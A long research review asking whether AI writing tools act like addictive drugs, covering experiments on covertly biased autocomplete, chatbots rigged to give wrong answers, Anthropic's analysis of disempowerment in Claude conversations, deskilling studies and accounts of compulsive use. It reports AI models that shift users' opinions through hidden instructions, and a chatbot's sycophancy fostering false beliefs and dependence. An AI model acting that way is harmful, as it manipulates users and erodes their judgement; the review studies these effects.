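Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some had autocomplete from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete users ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the people who wrote alone. The autocomplete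 also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

The 2023 study had no record of what people thought before they wrote, so for the second experiment the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant added that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not move.

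In the first experiment, about 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Comparing them with the control group is slightly unfair, because people who chose to refuse are not a random sample. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that also happened here, people who opposed the view the AI suggested were overrepresented among those who refused, which makes the group's shift toward that view more surprising.

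In the second experiment, the researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. These results suggest that the disclaimers under many chatbots, which warn that the model makes mistakes but don't identify them, may not prevent the shift either.

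These experiments show what a heavily biased tool can do over a few minutes, and they probably overstate what an ordinary one does. Jakesch and colleagues found that one hidden instruction was not enough to bias the tool reliably, because GPT-3's suggestions tended to match the views of writers who argued strongly for the other side. They therefore inserted a second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. Autocomplete without such instructions would presumably match its user's views more closely. But anyone who runs a writing tool could bias it with two short instructions.

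Naaman told Science News that flipping an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That figure illustrates how close elections can be. The experiments did not involve voting, and the researchers do not know whether the shift lasts for weeks or fades, or whether repeated exposure increases it.

### From "What do I think?" to "Do I agree?"

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for how people can absorb an opinion from text they refused to use. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then immediately replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures come from a closer look at the same data, not a replication.

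In the standard psychological account, writers search their memory for something relevant, put it into words and then judge the result. People often pause during the search, which is when inline autocomplete appears. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Bhat and colleagues call this attention capture.

The writer then decides whether to keep the suggestion, mostly by asking whether it seems right. This takes less effort than composing a sentence, and the standard is low. Some people accepted anything that did not contradict what they meant to say. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong".

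Finally, the writer personalizes the suggestion by changing a few words or adding an example, but usually keeps the idea. One participant, P7, accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then felt a need to explain why they had "said" it, and wrote about their own experience. By this stage, the writer is arguing for a point that came from the software. People tend to find arguments they have worked out themselves more persuasive than those from others, which may be why the opinion persists after they finish writing.

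Accepting only the suggestions they agree with does little to protect writers from a one-sided assistant, because most people agree with many statements on both sides of a question. For example, someone can believe both that social media helps old friends keep in touch and that it spreads lies. A writer who sees only the criticisms and agrees with each will produce a one-sided post without having accepted anything false. The participants felt in control because they could reject or rewrite any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

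Suggestions sometimes influenced what participants wrote about even when they rejected them. Two participants disliked what the assistant suggested and argued against it, so they were still writing about the assistant's topic.

In the larger data set, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds that a writer would cover it about four times as high. If 20% of writers would have covered a topic anyway, that would raise the share to about 50%. Counting only the words that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the share from 20% to about 29%.

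People with the hostile assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. Writers also influence the suggestions, because autocomplete continues what they have begun, and someone who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. This must account for part of the link between the suggestions and what people wrote, but it cannot explain the differences between the groups, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

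People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent so long reading its suggestions.

Three of the 19 found the assistant a constant nuisance, and one of them, a trained writer, typed fast to stop it from interrupting. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. If Bhat and colleagues are right about the process, this is a sensible precaution, and people who ask a chatbot to tidy up a finished draft should be influenced less than people who write with autocomplete. They did not test this, though, and a chatbot that edits a draft can still change its emphasis.

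### Following a chatbot into a mistake

These studies show that people's judgement changed, but not that it got worse, because an opinion about social media cannot be marked right or wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used reasoning puzzles, which do have correct answers. Their three experiments were preregistered, meaning that they recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance. Across the experiments, 1,372 people took part in 9,593 trials, each a single attempt at one question.

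The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. The third experiment used the same questions, but to encourage care, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

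| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, without payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points and a faulty one lowered it by almost 15. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

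That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway, since those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy measures the harm better, although it includes questions on which people never opened the chat. If the whole drop came from questions on which they did open it, accuracy on those questions fell by roughly 27 points.

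Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use an external aid to reduce mental work but still direct the reasoning, as when an engineer uses a calculator. Across the three experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2% of cases. Shaw and Nave count all of these as surrender, but an answer alone doesn't show how someone reached it. Their count would include someone who worked through the problem, made the same mistake and then saw that the chatbot's answer matched, as well as someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The true rate of surrender is therefore probably lower.

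The evidence on confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, accuracy without the chatbot fell from 47% to 33% under a 30-second limit. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice were 71% accurate when it was right and 12% accurate when it was wrong, so their accuracy depended heavily on the chatbot's.

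In the third experiment, payment and feedback made people more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answers, raising the rejection rate from 20.0% to 42.3%. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces surrender but does not eliminate it. They always introduced the two together, so the effect of payment can't be separated from that of feedback.

The table suggests a less hopeful reading, because payment and feedback also raised the scores of people working without the chatbot, by more than 20 points. Compared with working alone, using a faulty chatbot lowered scores by about 19 points with payment and feedback, and by about 12 without them. Each participant answered only one question alone, so the difference between 19 and 12 may be chance. But the table shows no sign that caution reduced the damage from a faulty chatbot, even though it improved people's answers.

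Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Their study gave people seven puzzles in one sitting, which is not enough to establish this. They say that other kinds of reasoning, and repeated use over time, still need testing.

### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave also say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since following a system that reasons better than you do may be the best policy. Their own results support this. In their first experiment, people with access to the chatbot got about 51% of answers correct on average, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

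Someone who gets 46% of the questions right alone will do better by always copying an adviser who gets 50% right, and much better by copying one who gets 95% right. The participants also had no reason to suspect that anyone had told the chatbot to make mistakes. A person misled by a rigged version of a normally reliable source was unlucky, not necessarily foolish.

But a good policy also includes checking answers when that is easy. It takes a few seconds to see that if the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs a dollar more, the two together cost $1.20, not $1.10. People in the first experiment accepted 92.7% of the correct answers they saw and 79.8% of the wrong ones, so they distinguished only slightly between the two. Their confidence also rose by about 12 points, more than twice as much as their accuracy.

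People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and people who reported greater trust in AI were more likely to follow it.

The case for deferring to AI is also weaker outside puzzles. A chatbot may be more accurate than its user about whether fracking contaminates groundwater, and the user would be sensible to take its answer seriously. But that is no reason to adopt its answer on how much contamination is worth accepting for cheaper gas. The co-writing experiments mixed both kinds of question. Participants had little reason to think the autocomplete was an authority on either, but most treated it as one. In the 2023 experiment, even when the assistant's suggestions contradicted people's opinions, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

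### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can show that an effect is possible without showing how often it occurs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the effect in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had access to data that outsiders rarely see. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

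The researchers were looking for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person comes to believe something false, makes a value judgement that does not reflect their own values, or acts against those values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it, and send a comment that does not express their position.

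A transcript rarely shows what a person valued or did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for false belief in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

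Signs that the harm had actually happened were rarer. Sharma and colleagues found them for false beliefs in 0.048% of 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found none for value judgements.

In some of these cases, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and the chatbot supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. The users sent the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one. Other users sent chatbot-drafted messages to partners, former partners or relatives and quickly regretted it, some saying "It wasn't me." They had let the chatbot make the same kind of choice a person makes when writing to a hurtful colleague, and realized afterwards that they would have chosen differently.

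The rates are low, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false belief.

That estimate is rough. The AI raters usually came within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, so they could have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The data come from one company's chatbot, and other chatbots may behave differently and attract different users. Actual harm is easy to miss because people who regret a message do not necessarily return to tell the chatbot. There is also no comparison group. Someone who sent a bad message with Claude's help might have sent a worse one without it, or none at all.

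In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. The chatbots or the people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The same was true when users had adopted a false belief, often after the chatbot had agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. This makes sense because users who regret an action know it turned out badly, while those who have adopted a false belief still think it is true.

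### Is this how a drug changes judgement?

AI writing tools can change what people think and decide, so they meet the first of the three tests, at least when the tool is biased or wrong. But they differ from an addictive drug because the direction of the change depends on what the text says. In the 2023 experiment, two assistants with the same model and interface had opposite effects: one made people more favourable to social media and the other made them more hostile. Shaw and Nave's chatbot improved people's answers when it was right and made them worse when it was wrong. Cocaine has no content that could be reversed, and on Robinson and Berridge's theory, it makes a vulnerable person want more of it, whatever that person believes about the drug.

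Much of what the experiments found resembles persuasion, which also works through content. But these tools don't persuade quite as an open argument does, since autocomplete had more effect than a list of the same arguments, and people's views shifted without their noticing and despite warnings. The tools are more like a newspaper that influences its readers by choosing which stories to cover. Bhat and colleagues quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who said that the press is much better at telling people "what to think about" than what to think. A tool that directed its users' attention in this way on behalf of a company or a government would be manipulating them, which is a serious charge even if they felt no urge to keep using it.

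Some of the language in this research makes the resemblance to drugs look closer than it is. Shaw and Nave describe a "dose–response relationship" between chatbot use and accuracy. In pharmacology, the phrase means that a larger dose has a larger effect. Shaw and Nave use it to mean that people who asked the chatbot more often gave more of its answers, right or wrong. Those people chose how often to ask, and nothing suggests that they developed tolerance.

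The experiments did not find craving either, but they were not designed to look for it. Participants in the co-writing experiments could not choose whether suggestions appeared, and no one checked whether they later wanted the assistant when writing without it. Shaw and Nave's participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, and they did not open it on almost half of the questions. After about four sentences, two of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. That may be how a habit begins, but they were responding to suggestions that had seemed good so far, and the session lasted only a few minutes.

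The behavior closest to compulsion appears in the Claude data. Sharma and colleagues describe people who asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first, worried about running out of messages, and kept coming back after saying they would act on their own. Coming back in this way sounds like a failed attempt to stop, but a single conversation cannot establish loss of control. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, the person's other sources of support had collapsed, which would be a reason to keep asking a chatbot for help even without a craving.

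## What happens when the tool is taken away?

A writing tool meets the second of the three tests if people who lose it do worse than they did before they had it, or worse than similar people who never had it. Several research teams have taken AI tools away from people and compared their performance with that of people who worked without AI throughout, but these studies tested arithmetic, reading or programming more often than writing.

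### Losing the chatbot partway through

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online, gave a randomly chosen group of them a chatbot for a few minutes, and then took it away.

In the first experiment, 354 people did 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared, and both groups did the last three problems alone. The AI group had been told in the instructions that the chatbot would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. Everyone received the same pay however well they did, and anyone could skip a problem, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

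The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and some improvements. In the third, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In the fraction experiments, the AI group did better than the control group while it had the chatbot. The table shows the results for the final three problems, which everyone did alone.

| | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
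|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out. To remove people who could not do fractions at all, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But such people in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the weakest members were mostly removed from the control group alone. In the worst case, where everyone excluded would have failed all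 three final problems, including them would bring both groups to about 55% and eliminate the gap. This possibility makes the first experiment weak evidence by itself.

In the second experiment, everyone first did three easy problems without help, and Liu and colleagues excluded only those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 41 people from each group. The control group also had a sidebar this time, showing worked examples they had already seen. It disappeared when the chatbot did, so both groups had to cope with a change on the screen. With these corrections, the gap in correct answers fell from 17 percentage points to 6. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was 7 points.

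Six points is a small effect for any one person. Over three problems, it comes to 0.18 of a problem, as if about one person in six had solved one fewer. The reading gap was larger, at 0.39 of a problem. But these effects followed a session of about 15 minutes, and many people use chatbots every day.

Some of the shortfall probably reflects less effort rather than less ability. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each experiment the AI group's extra skipping was about half as large as its shortfall in correct answers. Some of those who skipped would have got the answer wrong anyway, so the share due to effort is uncertain.

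The control group also had the advantage of practising during the session. One of the three final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of an earlier one. Most people in the control group had already tried it by hand, and those who got it wrong had seen the correct answer. Someone in the AI group might only have copied the answer from the sidebar. No group spent the same ten minutes on something unrelated, so the experiments cannot show whether the chatbot made people worse at fractions or just stopped them from getting better.

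### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Most (61%) said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% said for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it.

The losses were concentrated among people who had asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. They skipped 13%, compared with 5% for the hint group and 7% for the control group. They also scored 11 points lower than they had on the easy problems at the start, while the control group scored about the same as before.

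People chose how to use the chatbot, so the results don't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is safe. Those who went straight for the answers may have been different from the start. For example, they may have cared less about a study that paid a flat $3.40, which would also make them skip more problems once the chatbot was gone. Scores on the easy problems did not differ significantly between these groups, but three easy problems are a rough measure of skill and an even rougher measure of motivation.

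The people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. The chatbot can't have taught them fractions, since they didn't use it, so they must have been better at fractions, or more motivated, than the average participant. The people who relied on it most may also have been unusual from the start.

A school trial avoids this problem because the researchers decided what kind of help each student received. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested GPT-4 in mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and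 notes, another with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third with GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect their learning.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that when the students lost access, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had it. If the control group had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students had used the unrestricted tool as a "crutch" while practising. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this loss, but its students still had no clear advantage over the control group once the help was gone.

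Some kinds of AI help leave people better off. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, while those without help improved by less than 2%. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that people learned more from a guided learning tool than from a plain AI assistant, by a little over half a standard deviation, though the margin of error was wide. Both groups had AI, so the result cannot show whether either learned more than they would have without it.

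The form of a drug also matters. A nicotine patch, for example, is much less addictive than a cigarette. With AI help, the important difference seems to be how much thinking people still have to do themselves.

### Skills that people never acquire

Students are supposed to be learning, but professionals mostly want to get the job done. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what working programmers learn when they use an assistant for an unfamiliar task. Their 52 participants all knew how to program, and more than half had at least seven years' experience, but they were new to Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once.

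Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write a full, correct solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports averages of 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap. The AI group gained little in return, because it was not significantly faster. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

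Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| They began with a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| They repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
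| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| They asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the table can only suggest what matters. Letting the assistant write code may not itself do the damage, since the two people with the highest scores did so and then made sure they understood the code. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

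Mistakes seem to have helped programmers learn. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with it. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work.

However, nobody in this experiment knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group failed to gain a skill rather than losing one. That is different from deskilling, but it may be the more serious harm for young people, who have no earlier ability to fall back on.

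Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In their first trial run, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next run despite stricter instructions. This is poor evidence of compulsion, because the participants were paid online workers saving time. But it does cast some doubt on other online experiments. If some of Liu and colleagues' participants used a chatbot on the final problems, their supposedly unaided scores are too high.

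### Writing alone after writing with AI

The best-known study of what happens after people use AI is about writing. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used a chatbot, eighteen used a search engine and eighteen used neither. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

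The chatbot group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity at one electrode is linked to activity at another. People in that group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

Only the fourth session tested what happens when the tool is taken away. Eighteen people returned and swapped conditions, so those who had used the chatbot now wrote alone, and vice versa. Those who lost the chatbot showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as "under-engagement". They call the lasting harm from using AI "cognitive debt".

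Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into the study. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people, nearly three times as many as took part and almost nine times as many as came to the last session. They also point out that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if the groups did not differ, about 50 of 1,000 tests would show a difference by chance at the usual threshold, and it is unclear how consistently the researchers corrected for this.

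The report of the last session contradicts itself about whether the people who had lost the chatbot quoted their essays more or less accurately than the people who had just gained it. Stanković and colleagues also note that everyone in that session wrote on a familiar topic, and that no group kept its old tool for comparison. Practice with the topic could therefore account for some of the changes.

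The brain measurements are also hard to interpret. Weaker connectivity could come from a change of strategy, a shift of attention or lower motivation, and does not necessarily mean that someone is thinking less well. The quoting results do not fit well with the idea of a debt that grows as people hand over more work, because people who used a search engine quoted their essays as well as people who used no tool. It is also unsurprising that people struggle to quote sentences a chatbot wrote for them, since they might remember a friend's sentences no better.

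Stanković and colleagues seem right to conclude that the study offers no strong evidence that using a language model harms performance itself. A better reason to worry about the chatbot group would be evidence that they later wrote worse essays than people who had never used a chatbot.

Shen and Tamkin describe a more direct test by Wu and colleagues, who had people write everyday texts such as a Facebook post, a performance review and a welcoming email. AI improved the texts, but the improvement did not carry over when people then did other tasks alone. This doesn't show that they did worse than before they used AI, so the experimental evidence of impairment is weaker for writing than for fractions.

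### Four days without a language model

Experiments like these measure performance over minutes, usually on tasks that don't affect anyone's job. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten people in South Korea to give up language models for four consecutive working days. The participants included students, a junior software developer, a DJ and a private English teacher. The researchers chose people who used these tools often and whose questionnaire scores indicated dependence. The paper uses "withdrawal" to mean taking the tools away, not the symptoms of stopping a drug.

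The participants found the four days uncomfortable and frustrating, and compared them to living without a dishwasher, a car or a convenience store. Searching the web felt like hard work, since they had to think up keywords and piece the results together. Several were surprised by how long things took. The English teacher became nervous about it and had to rearrange her schedule or work late.

Some participants lowered their standards. One graduate student normally had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor, but decided during the study that her English did not have to be perfect. She also put tasks off until the study ended. Others gave up on tasks they would normally have handed to a chatbot.

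Participants also found it hard to ask colleagues for help. They worried about being a burden, and one feared being thought a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks other people questions he could easily look up. When they did ask, some found people more helpful than the chatbot. One participant thought colleagues would talk to each other more if the experiment lasted a year.

The participants also benefited from working without the tool. They understood their work better because they had to work out the reasoning themselves. The results felt like their own, and some were proud of them. With less time to spare, they had to decide which tasks mattered most, and several realised they had been giving a chatbot the work that defined their profession. This didn't always make them want to take the work back. The graduate student decided she was a researcher, not a developer, so learning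 to write code without help was not worth her time.

All ten participants said that language models had held back their skills. The developer, who had long pasted code back and forth without fully understanding it, described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could. She also had little desire to learn.

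Oh and colleagues nevertheless argue that the disruption should not count as evidence of lost skill. They compare language models to infrastructure, which people notice mainly when it fails. On this view, participants had organised their work around instant help, and losing it disrupted them much as a four-day railway closure would disrupt a town whose residents could still walk. Participants also faced social pressure to use the models. One participant's professor had told him to use a language model to get his paperwork over with. Another participant no longer considered it cheating and thought that only people who abstained were losing out.

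The railway comparison explains the frustration and the overtime well. It explains less well why a developer cannot find faults in his own code, unless he already lacked that skill before he used chatbots. The study cannot show whether he did, because it did not measure participants' abilities before they started using chatbots. Its ten participants were also heavy users chosen for their dependence, so they cannot represent everyone who uses ChatGPT.

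The diaries don't help measure craving either. Oh and colleagues asked people to write an entry whenever they felt the urge to use a language model, and at least five a day. Ten people wrote 200 entries over four days, which is exactly the required minimum.

### Missed practice or something like withdrawal?

Worse performance after the tool is taken away could have two explanations. People may have missed the practice that others were getting, or stopping may itself have unsettled them, somewhat as a coffee drinker cannot concentrate on the first morning without coffee.

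The two explanations make different predictions, especially about recovery.

| | Missed practice | Something like withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people who spent the time on something unrelated | About as good | Worse |
| Tasks affected | Those the tool had been doing | Other tasks as well |
| After a week without the tool or any practice | No better | Largely recovered |
| After a week of practising alone | Better | Better, but mostly because of the time that has passed |

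An experiment could tell them apart by adding a group that does crosswords while the others work on fractions, and testing everyone again a week later. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after removing the chatbot, and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

Most of the evidence so far favours missed practice over withdrawal. In the Turkish school, safeguards that kept students from relying on the chatbot removed most of the loss. Withdrawal would explain this less well, since those students lost a chatbot too. In the programming experiment, the gap was widest in finding faults, the part of the work the AI group had practised least. The repeated fraction problem also gave the control group an obvious advantage.

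Missed practice explains the reading experiment less well. American adults have been reading for years, so missing five practice questions should not make much difference to their reading. Practice may have taught people something about the format, since the questions were all similar. But the AI group also gave up more often, skipping 8% of the final problems while the control group skipped 1%. A "skip" included any answer given in under five seconds, which was too little time to read the text.

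Liu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot changes people's sense of how long a task should take. After ten minutes of instant answers, ordinary effort feels excessive, just as 30 miles an hour feels slow to a driver who has just left the motorway. They add that this effect could grow with use, because each task people hand over makes the next one seem more tiring to do alone. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up too soon.

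The first of these mechanisms resembles withdrawal in one respect, because people would feel worse off than if they had never had the tool. But the driver gets used to the slower road within minutes and doesn't crave the motorway. Liu and colleagues did not measure distress, and they could not confirm that the AI group gave up more often in the second experiment, which had the best controls.

The diary study does not show whether discomfort rises and then fades over several days, as it does when people give up coffee. Each entry included a stress rating from 1 to 5, but Oh and colleagues do not report how the ratings changed from day to day. Four days may also be too short to see a recovery.

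Evidence over longer periods is thin, but it also suggests missed practice. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested retention. This decline lasted, whereas a withdrawal effect should have faded. The analysis was observational, so other changes over the decade may have contributed. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework had a lasting drop in performance.

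If the harm built up steadily, longer trials should show worse results than shorter ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. That is mildly reassuring, but a university course with planned exercises is a poor guide to the effects of having a chatbot write everything for years. So Hanna's claim that the impairment deepens with use remains untested for the users he had in mind.

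Deskilling in the strict sense would take years to develop and is difficult to study. Some of the evidence comes from medicine, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported signs of it among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused those signs. AI researchers have paid the subject little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences, which published about 18,000 papers in 2025, and found none on deskilling.

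If the trouble is something like withdrawal, someone who wants to write well alone again only has to stay away from the chatbot until the withdrawal passes. But if the trouble comes from missed practice, a month without the chatbot will do little good unless they spend some of it writing.

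## Do users lose control over their use?

Someone who writes badly without a chatbot may still be able to stop using one at any time. To meet the third test, users of a writing tool would have to try repeatedly to cut down, fail, and keep using it even though it was seriously harming them. Some people describe their chatbot use this way, but few of them are talking about help with writing.

### The case for a new addiction

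In 2025, Kooli and colleagues proposed a disorder called "Generative AI Addiction Syndrome", in which users compulsively create things with AI. They contrasted it with habits such as scrolling, in which people mostly take in what others have made. Sun and colleagues cite them for the view that such behaviour, like a recognised addiction, involves impaired control, tolerance, withdrawal and harm to everyday functioning. The description would fit someone who co-writes a novel with ChatGPT until four every morning, but the proposal is not evidence that anyone has the disorder.

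Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also argue for treating chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. They focus on people who turn to chatbots for comfort and company, and warn that intensive use may strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, rarely, contribute to psychotic symptoms. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes how users on a Reddit forum reacted with grief, anger and distress when the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, a reaction the review likens to withdrawal. The comparison is loose, since people also grieve when a friend moves abroad. People also seem unlikely to grieve like this over a tool that drafts business documents.

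### What people on Reddit describe

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the most detailed accounts of lost control in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and kept 334 in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive.

Some of these accounts are alarming. One person reinstalled the app every time they deleted it, and felt physical pain in their chest when doing anything else. Another stayed up with chatbots until the early morning before going to work, and replaced dating and friends with these conversations. If the accounts are accurate, both people had lost control and were coming to harm.

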